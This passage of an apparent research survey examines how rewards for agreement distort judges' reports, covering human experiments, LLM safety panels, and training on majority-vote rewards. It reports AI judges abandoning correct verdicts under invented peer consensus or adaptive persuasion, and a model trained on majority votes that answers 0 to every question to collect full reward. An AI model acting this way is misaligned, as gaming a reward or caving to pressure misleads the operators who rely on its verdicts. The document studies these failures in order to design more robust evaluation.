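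A third problem is that the flat-pay players played alone, so some of the dishonesty in the other treatments could have come from copying peers rather than from the reward. A treatment with flat pay and visible peers would have separated the two effects. But copying alone can't explain the results, because groups moved towards M&M's under the first rule and gummy bears under the second, and those treatments differed only in the payment table.

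### Rewards for accuracy and agreement together

People distort their reports less when accuracy also counts. In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010), 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, estimated a hidden number. Each saw a private cue and a cue shared with a partner, both within 10 of the true value, and the partners changed every round. When people were paid only for accuracy, they gave the two cues equal weight, which is the honest report. When they were also paid for being close to their partner's estimate, they gave the shared cue more weight, but less than they would in equilibrium.

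When half the reward was for closeness, the average weight on the private cue was 0.44. This is about halfway between the honest weight of 0.50 and the level-1 weight of 0.375, so a mixture of honest and level-1 reporters would produce it. If the judges on a large panel behaved like this, the squared error of the panel's average would be about 25% higher than with honest reports, compared with 78% higher in equilibrium.

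Cornand and Heinemann also tried paying people only for how closely their reports matched their partner's. Partners could have matched perfectly by both reporting the shared cue, but they still gave some weight to their private cues, even though this cost them money. They may have underused the shared cue partly because they underestimated how much it revealed about their partner's beliefs. They made this mistake when asked to predict their partner's estimate, but it was too small to fully explain the underuse.

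Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2011), in *Level-k Reasoning in a Generalized Beauty Contest*, ran a similar experiment with 90 people, typically undergraduates, in groups of four that changed every round. The weight on closeness ranged from 0.15 to 0.95. In the version most like a grading panel, each person had a private cue and a shared one, and tried to be close to both the truth and the others' average. In two other versions, the target was half of the others' average, which made the task more like a guessing game. One kept the private cue, and the other made both cues public.

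On average, people again relied less on the shared cue in the panel-like version than equilibrium predicts. Level-k reasoning predicts this too, but few individuals in that version fit its predictions. Shapiro and colleagues checked whether each person's reports over five rounds stayed close to the predictions for level 1, 2 or 3, and the table shows how often they did.

| Version | Weight on closeness 0.15 | Weight on closeness 0.95 |
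|---|---|---|
| Private cue, target is the average (most like a panel) | 13% | 17% |
| Private cue, target is half the average | 7% | 29% |
| Both cues public, target is half the average | 12% | 86% |

Level-k therefore works best when closeness matters most and everyone has the same information. On most panels, judges don't have the same information, because each forms its own impression of an item.

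In an earlier analysis of 60 participants, Shapiro and colleagues also fitted the cognitive hierarchy model. Their estimates of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, never rose above 0.34 in the panel-like version, but reached about 5 with public cues and the highest weight on closeness. This gap probably overstates the difference in how much participants reasoned. The model treats any report it can't explain as level 0, so a low estimate may only show that the model fits badly.

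Some of the people it did explain may have been reporting honestly. In the panel-like version, 27 of the five-round stretches matched some level of reasoning or the equilibrium, and 17 of those matched the naive judge described earlier, who reports the same things as an honest judge.

These experiments support the formula's prediction that a mixed score, by rewarding closeness, pulls the average report towards shared information. They provide much less support for its predictions about individual judges.

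### Judges who avoid standing out

*Extreme Sports Evaluation* (Lee, 2004) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which figure skating judges are themselves assessed on how closely their scores match those of the other judges. This gives them a reason to avoid unusual scores, a behavior Lee calls "outlier aversion".

*Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance* (Lee, 2004) reports that individual judges adjusted their scores within a competition to reach a target level of agreement with the rest of the panel. The spread of scores also depended on which system the sport used to assess its judges. Judges with similar training and taste would agree to some extent under any system, so a change in the spread when the system changes suggests that the judges were responding to the incentive. A later version of the study, *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), used scores from the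 World Championships between 2001 and 2003 and again found that judges adjusted their scores.

Skating has no answer key, so nobody can say how much accuracy the panels lost. A judge who moves towards the others might sometimes be correcting a mistake. Lee concludes that agreement may be a poor measure of whether an evaluation system is valid.

### A peer-based reward that encouraged effort

Paying people according to what their peers report doesn't always make them dishonest. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested a simple alternative to paying for a match. The operator announces the share of "yes" answers it expects to a yes-or-no question, and people then answer. Those who say "yes" earn the actual share minus the expected share, and those who say "no" earn the expected share minus the actual share. If the operator expects 60% to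 say "yes" and 70% do, each "yes" earns 10 points and each "no" loses 10.

People earn the reward by giving an answer that is more common than expected, even if it isn't the majority answer. Someone whose own experience is "yes" should raise their estimate of how many others will say "yes", which gives them a reason to say it too. The same reasoning applies to someone whose experience is "no".

In the first study, 210 students saw pairs of virtual boxes containing yellow and blue balls in different proportions, and guessed which box a coin flip had selected. Before guessing, they could draw one ball from the selected box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. Getting information therefore took effort, unlike in the candy game. One group received flat pay, another gained or lost 20 pence depending on whether each guess was right, and a third received the peer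 bet.

Compared with flat pay, the peer bet raised the share of draws that people worked for by 14 to 16 percentage points, and paying for accuracy raised it by 23. Baillon and colleagues set the expected bonuses for the two to be about equal, so the peer bet may have had a smaller effect because people were unsure what others would pick, or because the bet was harder to understand. People who drew a ball usually picked the box it pointed to, including when they received flat pay. The study therefore shows that the peer bet encouraged effort without making people dishonest, but not that it made them more honest.

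The peer bet's tipping shares are no better than those of the first candy rule. Suppose the left box has 80 yellow balls out of 100 and the right box has 40, so the operator expects 60% of people to pick the left box. After drawing a blue ball, an honest player expects 50% of honest peers to pick the left box. If more than 20% of all peers always pick the left box, the player does better by picking it too. After a yellow ball, the player does better by picking the right box if more than 10% of peers always pick it.

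One likely reason people stayed honest is that they didn't play repeatedly in a small fixed group whose choices they could see, so nobody could lead the others to a uniform answer. The people who skipped the draw also did little damage, because together they picked the left box about as often as the operator expected. That makes the bet less rewarding for everyone else but doesn't favour either answer.

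Unanimity is also less attractive than in the candy game, because the rule cancels all payments if everybody gives the same answer. This offers little protection, though, because a single dissenter is enough to restore the payments. If all but one member of a large group said "yes" when the operator expected 60%, each person who said "yes" would earn close to 40 points, at the expense of the operator and the dissenter. A panel of judges that could coordinate might discover this.

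The second study used questions whose answers nobody could check. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 642 students in the UK said whether they had recently been in situations that went against official guidance, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. The peer bet used the previous week's share of "true" answers as the expected share. When the questions asked about situations that had happened at least once, the bet raised admissions by 10 or 11 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing people the previous week's share without the bet had no clear effect.

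Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as a sign that people remembered more carefully or overcame embarrassment. But a strategic respondent might have answered "true" more often too. The first week's bet took its benchmark from a survey with flat pay, so anyone who expected the bonus to make other people more candid could profit by saying "true", whatever they had done. The boxes study is better evidence of honesty because the researchers knew which ball each person had drawn.

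## What AI judges do when they see their peers or are rewarded for agreement

Gao and colleagues knew which candy each player had drawn, paid the players for agreeing, and counted how often they lied. No published experiment appears to have done the same with AI judges while recording their private judgements separately. Researchers have studied judges that read other judges' verdicts, judges that agree without contact, and models trained to agree with a majority. A panel can agree too much in all three cases, but only the trained models were rewarded for agreeing.

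### Judges that read other verdicts

Language models tend to shift toward a stated majority, and Weng, Chen and Wang published a benchmark for this in 2025. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how this shift affects a panel's vote. Six open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, labelled items from six datasets as safe or unsafe, once alone and once after reading a message from six simulated peers. In one version of the message all six peers gave the wrong label, and in a control version they all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. The table shows how often benign items were called unsafe.

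| Condition | Average model | Panel majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers answer "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models worked alone, the majority raised fewer false alarms than the average member, as a panel should. After the models saw the wrong labels, the majority flagged every benign item in all six datasets, even though the average model still got one in eight right. This can happen when most of the correct verdicts come from the same model. If five models are always wrong and the sixth is wrong a quarter of the time, the average error rate is 87.5%, but the majority is always wrong.

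The models might have been treating their peers' verdicts as evidence, since nothing available to them showed that the peers were only lines of text written to mislead them. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that an item is safe, and six peers, each independently right 70% of the time, all call it unsafe. Their verdicts multiply the odds of "unsafe" by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161, so the judge should end up about 89% sure that the item is unsafe.

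Some of the results are hard to explain as learning, though. Peers who abstain provide no evidence about an item, yet false alarms rose from 36% to 57% when they appeared. Gemma 2 9B raised its average harm score for benign content from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10. (Part of this may come from asking the same question twice, since the control doesn't separate the two.)

The models also gave up verdicts they had seemed sure of. They switched to "unsafe" on 86% of the benign items they had given the lowest possible harm score, compared with 65% of those they had scored higher. A judge that was learning should need more evidence to abandon a confident verdict. However, this comparison pools all six models, so it may only show that the models that often give the lowest score are also the easiest to sway.

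When a model's verdict differed from the peers' label, it switched 75% of the time if that label was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". Caution learned in safety training is one possible reason. Another is that "unsafe" was option A in the prompt that Hu and Qu print, and models sometimes favour the first option when uncertain. The two percentages also come from different mixtures of models and items, which may explain part of the gap.

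A judge's resistance to one kind of message didn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Mistral 7B readily followed peers who called benign items unsafe, but it kept all its correct verdicts when a single "senior" reviewer called harmful items safe. Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 99% of its correct verdicts in that second test. Newer models weren't consistently more resistant. In a small test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on 8–20% of benign items after seeing wrong peer labels, depending on the dataset, while the later GPT-5.4 mini did so on 12–58%.

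Nothing in these prompts rewarded agreement, so a judge reasoning strategically would have had to guess that the operator wanted it. Deference explains more of the pattern than strategic reasoning does, though some of the models may also have been learning from the other judges. After Qwen 2.5 7B shifted its verdicts, telling it to think independently reversed only 44% of those shifts.

### Frontier judges under pushback

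Stronger models are also suggestible. For *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for verdicts and then challenged those verdicts. The tasks included spotting unsafe content and AI-written text. In one test, another model tried to change the judge's mind, adapting its arguments as the conversation went on. The other challenges repeated the same message for ten turns, such as a made-up claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the judge.

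The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original. On the five-point scale, a verdict counted as different only if it moved by two points or more.

| Challenge | Two options, turn 1 | Two options, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
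| Claimed expert disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

For comparison, repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The invented consensus was the most effective opening challenge and worked better when repeated than when mixed with the other messages.

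A judge could reasonably learn something from hearing that three reviewers disagree, but hearing the same claim nine more times should add almost nothing. Yet on the five-point scale, the share of changed verdicts rose from 22% to 40%. Learning is a better explanation for which verdicts changed than for this increase. Verdicts changed most on items where the nine models had disagreed before any pressure, and a judge should give up a verdict more easily when it was unsure to begin with.

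Most of the changes made the verdicts worse, including 56% to 63% of those caused by the repeated or mixed challenges and 70% of those caused by the adaptive persuader. These figures don't show that judges ignored the merits of the items. If a judge is right on 70% of two-option items and changes its verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will be for the worse. The figure could fall to 60% if the same judge changed its wrong verdicts at a somewhat higher rate than its right ones.

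The researchers also chose difficult items, which inflated the rates. In a more typical sample from one dataset, judges changed their verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often under every challenge except the adaptive persuader.

The direction of the changes depended on the response format. They leaned toward stricter verdicts such as "unsafe" when there were two options, but toward more permissive ones on the five-point scale. Hu and Qu's models chose between two options, so the format may account for part of their shift toward "unsafe". An operator would need to test the scale it uses to learn whether pressure makes its judges stricter or more lenient.

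### The same answer beside different discussions

Judges sometimes see the discussion that led to the answer they are grading. If their ratings change, the peers may have changed the answer, the judge's opinion of it, or both. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A model answered a question, read the views of six simulated people, and answered again. Judges then rated the new answer from 1 to 5, once with the six views visible and once without them.

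On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when it could see six correct peers and lower ratings when it could see six wrong ones. In the fitted model, correct peers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, and wrong peers divided them by the same factor. Ratings from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini moved in the opposite direction, and those from Qwen 2.5 7B barely moved. Averaging the ratings of such judges could hide these opposing shifts.

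The fitted model doesn't account for whether the rated answer agrees with the peers, so a judge that gives lower ratings when it sees wrong peers hasn't necessarily sided with them. Mistral may have marked answers down for disagreeing with the six people. The judges that gave higher ratings may have been more impressed by a decent answer when they saw it next to six bad ones, which would be a contrast effect rather than conformity. Both explanations are guesses.

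The judges also had good reason to look for help, because they were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones without an answer key. Without the key, they gave correct answers an average rating of 3.9 and wrong answers 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. A judge that can't tell which answers are correct may treat others' views as evidence, so some of the reaction could be learning. Guerra and colleagues didn't test whether the reaction disappears when judges have both the key and the discussion.

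When the model that answers the questions saw claims presented as the views of six named people, the average quality rating of its revised answers was 0.07 to 0.15 points lower than when it saw the same text repeated six times. The judges rated these answers without seeing the discussion. The difference could reflect either deference or learning, because six separate people would provide more evidence than one repeated statement.

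### Agreement without any contact

Keeping verdicts hidden removes all of these influences, but even then AI judges often agree far more than one would expect from their accuracy. The *effective number of votes* measures how much independent information their verdicts contain.

Suppose that k judges have errors of the same size, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of their average error is

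σ² [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

With n fully independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven companies, which gives the 2.2 effective votes mentioned earlier. At that correlation, five judges would provide about 2.0 effective votes, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

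Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped. On the main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent.

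From the verdicts alone, the nine judges look as if they coordinated. Each was right about 68% of the time, so if their verdicts had been independent, all nine would have been correct together on about 31 of the 1,000 items. They were all correct on 290. They also all chose the same wrong label on another 29, so 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Shared beliefs about a subject can have the same effect. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports on a company's attempts to predict which of two versions of a web page had done better with real visitors. AI judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but with the real results at only about 0.2. On 31 pages where two separate runs each produced a unanimous verdict, the runs agreed every time. Yet the later run's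 unanimous verdicts predicted visitors' preferences no better than chance.

People aren't necessarily more independent than models. Fifteen human experts on the same task agreed at 0.53, predicted the results no better than chance, and provided about 1.8 effective votes. Kohli's estimate for people is much higher, between 4.0 and 5.8, but it comes from drawing labels at random from a pool of 100 per item. That procedure can't capture a bias that makes the same person err the same way on many items. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from these two figures whether people or models make more independent panels.

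Correlated errors also reduce how much a judge should learn from its peers. Six judges with Kohli's average correlation provide about as much information as two independent ones. As a rough guide, if each is right 70% of the time and all six call an item unsafe, their verdicts multiply the odds of "unsafe" by about 5.6, compared with 161 if they were independent. The judge that was 95% sure the item was safe should still be about 77% sure. A model that switches after seeing six AI verdicts may therefore be reasoning correctly from the mistaken belief that its peers are independent.

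The effective number of votes doesn't reveal every failure of a panel. When the peers in Hu and Qu's study gave the wrong label, the majority failed about as often as it would have with independent errors, because each model's own error rate was high. If every judge flags every benign item, their errors on those items don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. An operator therefore needs to know how often the judges are wrong as well as how closely their errors are correlated.

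### Training a model to agree with the majority

A model can also learn to agree through training, without seeing or thinking about any peers. One common method has the model answer the same question several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Each answer that matches it earns 1 point, and all others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, so the model learns to agree with its own other attempts, which are in effect its peers.

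Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the wrong one 60% of the time. If it answers 15 times, the wrong answer has a 79% chance of winning a majority vote. Training on that vote makes the model give the wrong answer more often, so the wrong answer is even more likely to win the next vote.

| Chance of giving an answer | Chance that it wins a vote of 15 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
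| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 99.6% |

The calculation is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so an early lead tends to persist unless something learned from other questions reverses it.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. The paper prints two of the model's answers from update 846. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it gives 0 as its final answer to both questions.

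The model's attempts at each question all ended in 0, so they agreed and earned full marks. Rahman and colleagues say the model gives this answer whatever the problem, although they print only the two examples. Its working still contains what looks like its private judgement, but its report no longer depends on that judgement. This is an uninformative equilibrium, like that of players who always claim M&M's. The printed reasoning contains no mention of peers or rewards.

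Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn this kind of reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. In their experiments, though, majority-vote training worked about as well as training on correct answers. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 67.8% of a set of maths problems after majority-vote training and 67.4% after a standard version of training on correct answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 51.0% and 51.8%.

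### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for these successes. Each update combines what the model learns from a batch of questions, 256 in the main experiment, into one change to its parameters. In the models measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority on one question therefore does little damage by itself. The damage depends on whether the wrong majorities on many questions push the model in the same direction.

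If the errors from majority voting push the update in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out. Their combined size grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the combined size of pushes that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to that number. Going from 256 questions to 1,024 would then multiply the useful part of the update by about four and the errors by only two. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors were about as unrelated as the effects of a random reward, whereas the updates from correct answers had a clear common direction.

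They tested the idea by giving some answers the wrong reward. In one version they chose these answers at random, and in another they chose the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated how closely the average update matched the direction of an update based on correct rewards. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means that training pushes partly the wrong way.

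| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Errors chosen at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors chosen by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| More errors chosen by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The value above 1 reflects sampling error. Errors that followed a common rule were very damaging, while the same number of random errors did almost no harm.

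Training on many other questions can correct a model's wrong majority answer to a question, so lock-in on a single question is not inevitable. Qwen3 4B's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems that it didn't train on. After 20 updates with the majority-vote reward, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

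Training on majority votes still improved accuracy less than training on correct answers. On a wider set of 500 problems, the model's most common answer out of 64 was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes, and 84.5% after training on correct answers. During majority-vote training, the gap between the reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, as the model put more weight on its wrong majority answers. The gap stayed at 9 to 10 points during training on correct answers.

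These results are compatible with the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues followed one model for 20 updates, while the collapse came after hundreds. Answering 0 to everything is also an extreme case of the errors Wilson and colleagues warn about, because it pushes the model in the same direction on every question. Once that answer starts winning votes on many questions, larger batches would reinforce it instead of cancelling it out.

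The starting model matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting initially helped only models with extra training in maths. It helped Llama 3.2 3B after they trained it on worked solutions, and helped most when they first trained it on more maths text. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning wasn't enough. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence that the same reward will be safe for another.

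### Why graders may be easier to corrupt than problem solvers

These experiments trained models to solve problems. Training a grader on majority agreement could be riskier, because a grader can wrongly answer "pass" on many items, while wrong answers to different maths problems usually differ. If a grader tends to pass neat but flawed proofs, each wrong majority will reinforce its tendency to pass neat work. By Wilson and colleagues' reasoning, adding more proofs to each batch wouldn't remove that error.

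As in the candy example, a grader can get a higher reward by passing every item than by grading honestly. If reports that ignore the item come up often enough during training, the higher reward will reinforce them, even without any understanding of the incentive.

Whether it gets there from an honest start depends on how clearly separated the impressions are. With the two clearly separated impressions of the candy example, honesty is the best response to honest peers, so small changes to an honest grader would lower its reward. With the finer impressions of the example with a pass mark of 0.1, small changes could raise its reward, because a grader's best threshold is always twice its peers' current one. Each update would raise the grader's threshold a little, and its peers' updates would then raise the best threshold further.

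Graders that train on one another's verdicts could therefore drift toward failing nearly everything, as judges would at ever higher levels of reasoning. Each update has the effect of a fraction of a reasoning step, even though no grader thinks about its peers. None of these training studies tested graders, so this is a prediction, and the speed of the drift would depend on the training method.

The operator can check for this by comparing the reward with accuracy on items that have trusted answers. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the reward rose faster than accuracy while performance was still improving, so agreement alone would have overstated the training's success.

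### What a direct test would look like

Bito and colleagues' performance-review experiment came close to rewarding judges for agreement at the time of grading, but its task was a choice between a banana and an apple, which has no right answer for a judge to misreport.

A direct test would use items with known answers and an explicit table of points. Each judge would first give its private judgement, with no reward for agreement, and estimate how likely a peer is to pass the item. In a separate conversation, it would grade the same item and earn points for matching either an expert or a hidden peer. The judge would never see a peer's verdict, so it couldn't learn from it or defer to it.

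Under the first table of candy payments, a judge that calculates its expected payment should pass a proof it believes is flawed whenever it thinks a peer has more than a 47.8% chance of passing it. If the experimenter raises the break-even point to 59%, the judge should go back to failing the proofs where its estimate falls between the two figures. A judge that merely associates the word "agreement" with leniency would have no reason to change its verdicts on those proofs in particular.

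Recent models can follow many steps of strategic reasoning when a prompt describes their opponents, so they could probably do this calculation. It is unknown whether offering them points in a prompt would lead them to act on it. The effect could be close to zero for some models and large for others, and the experiments on peer pressure, shared errors and training don't provide a reliable way to predict which.

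## Scoring judges against answers their peers cannot influence

Scoring judges against an expert's verdict with a proper scoring rule keeps strategic judges honest whatever their peers do, because the score doesn't depend on the peers' reports. Judges at levels 1, 2 and 50 all report honestly, even if they believe that level-0 judges pass everything. Only level-0 judges may still misreport, because they don't respond to the score.

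The expert has to mark the item without seeing the panel's reports. Otherwise, seeing four passes might sway the expert, and a judge would again have a reason to predict its peers' reports.

### Checking a random share of the items

Few operators can afford an expert for every item. Suppose an expert marks a randomly chosen share p of the items. A judge earns R for matching the expert on those items and B for matching a random peer on the rest. The operator may have chosen B, or B may represent a pressure the operator can't remove, such as a platform that drops judges who often disagree with the others.

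The grader of the neat but flawed proof thinks there is an 80% chance that it is flawed and a 90% chance that a peer will pass it. If the expert is always right, "fail" earns 0.8R on average when the expert checks the proof and 0.1B when the expert doesn't. "Pass" earns 0.2R and 0.9B. Honesty pays better if

p × 0.6R > (1 − p) × 0.8B

If a match with the expert earns the same reward as a match with a peer, the operator has to check more than 57% of items. If it earns ten times as much, checking 12% is enough.

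To cover any belief about the peers, take the worst case, in which the judge is certain that they will all give the opposite verdict. Let π be the probability, in the judge's eyes, that the expert will agree with its honest verdict. Honesty is then the best report if

p > B / [B + R(2π − 1)]

| How sure the judge is that the expert will agree | R = B | R = 5B | R = 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
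| 80% | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| 95% | 53% | 18% | 5% |

Spot checks therefore protect the clear cases first. A judge that is barely more than 50% sure will still follow its peers unless the operator checks nearly everything. Raising R helps, but a very large reward for a very rare check works only on a judge that maximizes its average score and ignores risk. Removing the agreement reward, if the operator can, takes far fewer resources than outweighing it. With B at zero, any share of checks is enough, as long as the judge can form an opinion without effort.

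### Paying for the effort of reading

Instead of rewarding agreement, the operator can give a flat reward for each unchecked item. Flat rewards did well in the candy experiment, but honesty took the players no effort there. A judge given a 20-page proof earns the same flat reward whether it reads the proof or guesses. A language model doesn't get tired, but training that penalises long reasoning could also lead it to skip the work.

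Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how many checks this takes. Suppose that reading costs the judge c. On a checked item, a judge that reads earns H on average, and one that makes the best possible guess without reading earns L. Reading is worthwhile if pH − c > pL, or

p > c / (H − L)

The flat payment drops out because the judge gets it either way.

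In the earlier panel, half the items are sound, and judges form a pass impression of 70% of sound items and 20% of flawed ones. Suppose a match with the expert earns 1 point and reading an item takes effort equivalent to losing 0.02 points. If the expert is always right, careful judges match 75% of the time and judges who fail everything match 50%, so the operator must have the expert check 8% of items to make reading worthwhile. If the expert is no more reliable than the judges, the match rates are 63% and 55%, and the share to check rises to 25%. A cheaper but less reliable expert may therefore cost more overall. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite an earlier study of their own in which a system of this kind worked well over three years of a large class.

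The operator can save some of this work by checking the rarer verdict more often. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, derived the best check rates for a scheme that pays only for matching the expert on a checked item. For the panel with the unreliable expert, their formulas give rates of 14% for "fail" reports and 18% for "pass" reports, instead of 25% for all reports. At these rates, a judge earns the same by always reporting "fail", always reporting "pass" or reading carefully, so slightly higher rates make reading the best choice. With five judges per item, the expert marks about 17% of items. The saving is larger when one verdict is much more common. In an example where 80% of assignments are good and three students grade each one with 90% accuracy, a teaching assistant has to mark 18% of assignments instead of 50%.

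Zarkoob and colleagues proved that checking more often when the panel's reports look suspicious as a group can't reduce the workload any further. It would also give judges a new reason to think about their peers. The researchers found that the operator must sometimes ignore an expert mark it already has. If one student gives the rare verdict and triggers a check, scoring every other student against that expert mark would reward the common verdict more often, which makes it more tempting to give that verdict without reading.

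### Whether peer prediction reduces the checking

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, for a wide range of schemes, paying judges for unchecked items according to how their reports relate to their peers' reports requires at least as many checks as paying a flat amount. This holds even though the peers' reports contain information about those items.

The panel with the unreliable expert shows why. Suppose a match with a peer earns 1 point on every unchecked item. If all the judges fail everything, each earns 1 on an unchecked item and 0.55 on a checked one. If they all read, each earns 0.63 on either kind of item, minus 0.02 for the effort. Reading earns them more only when the operator checks about 87% of items, compared with 25% under flat pay. Under flat pay, the checks only have to make up for one judge's effort, while here they also have to outweigh the reward for failing everything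 together.

More refined schemes reduce the reward for giving the same report on every item, but judges can still coordinate on a surface cue such as length or layout. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a scheme which uses only the reports, with no prior knowledge of their statistics, can't distinguish reports based on quality from reports based on such a cue. If the scheme rewards one statistical pattern more than another, there will be some task where layout produces the better-rewarded pattern and quality produces the other. No such scheme can therefore guarantee that honest reporting is the equilibrium with the highest reward. The first version of the argument assumed that the cue was unrelated to quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) allows a cue that is somewhat related to quality, provided judges agree about the cue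 more than they agree about quality.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result is narrower than the original subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", suggests. It holds the size of the reward fixed, although an operator could check fewer items and pay more for each. It adds up payments item by item, although tournaments often motivate effort for less money. It also assumes that all judges who don't read the items see exactly the same cue.

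Their sharpest objection is to the theorem's premise. The theorem covers only schemes under which judges would all earn more by not reading, even if reading were free. But if reading were free, flat pay with any checks at all would produce honest reports, so the premise already makes the peer scheme worthless by this measure.

Xu and colleagues ask what share of items an operator would have to check to motivate judges as well as comparing their reports with peers' does. In one simulation with 50 workers and five reports per item, simple matching did better than checking 60% of items. However, the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort answered at random, so they had no shared cue to coordinate on. The simulation therefore shows that peers' reports can reveal low effort, but it doesn't test whether judges stay honest.

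Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort cues are common. In their example, a person labelling a language model's answers can judge more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. AI judges share many of their errors even without contact, so the pessimistic assumption probably fits them better than the assumption that they guess independently.

### Subtracting the other judges' scores

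An operator may also want to score judges relative to one another, for example to avoid paying them anything overall. The betting scheme of Pennock and colleagues subtracts the other judges' average score from each judge's own, so gains and losses cancel.

The proof that judges stay honest is short. If a level-k judge reports q, its expected payoff is

E[S(q, X)] − the average of E[S(q_j, X)] over the other participants

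where S is a proper scoring rule, X is the true outcome, q_j is another participant's report, and the judge calculates each expectation from what it has seen. If the decision to take part at level k − 1 doesn't depend on what a judge saw, the level-k judge knows exactly who its opponents will be, and its own report can't change the second term. It therefore maximises the first term, which is highest when q is its real belief.

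The proof fails without that condition. Suppose a judge thinks a proof it is grading is 60% likely to be flawed. Its only possible opponent is right 70% of the time and bets only when it sees a flaw. The judge's report matters only if the opponent bets, and that bet is evidence of a flaw. The judge therefore reports 78%, the chance of a flaw given that the opponent bets, instead of 60%. AI judges that can answer "unsure" could create the same problem if they use that option more for some verdicts than for others.

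Pennock and colleagues proved that, when the condition holds, a judge takes part only if its expected score, calculated before it sees the item, exceeds the average for the opponents it expects. Suppose five judges are right 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, half the items are flawed, and the operator uses the Brier score. At level 0 everyone takes part. At level 1 only the two best judges do, because only they expect to beat their opponents' average. At level 2 only the best judge takes part, and at level 3 that judge expects no opponents, so nobody does. Participation falls to zero in the same way for any panel that meets the condition at every level.

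The operator can slow this down by choosing a scoring rule that punishes inaccurate judges less, but such a rule also gives judges less reason to prefer the honest report. Requiring every judge to report is simpler. The judges should still be unable to talk to one another, because each now gains when the others are wrong.

### Prizes for the best judge

A prize for the single most accurate judge rewards extreme reports. Suppose five judges all think a proof is 80% likely to be flawed, and the prize goes to the one with the best Brier score on that proof. If they all report 80%, they tie, and each has a 20% chance of the prize. If a level-1 judge reports 100% while the others report 80%, it wins whenever the proof is flawed, which is 80% of the time. But if everyone reports 100%, each has only a 16% chance, because they share the prize when the proof is flawed and are all equally wrong when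 it is sound.

(Even with a tie when the proof is sound, each judge's total chance would be 20%, and no better.)

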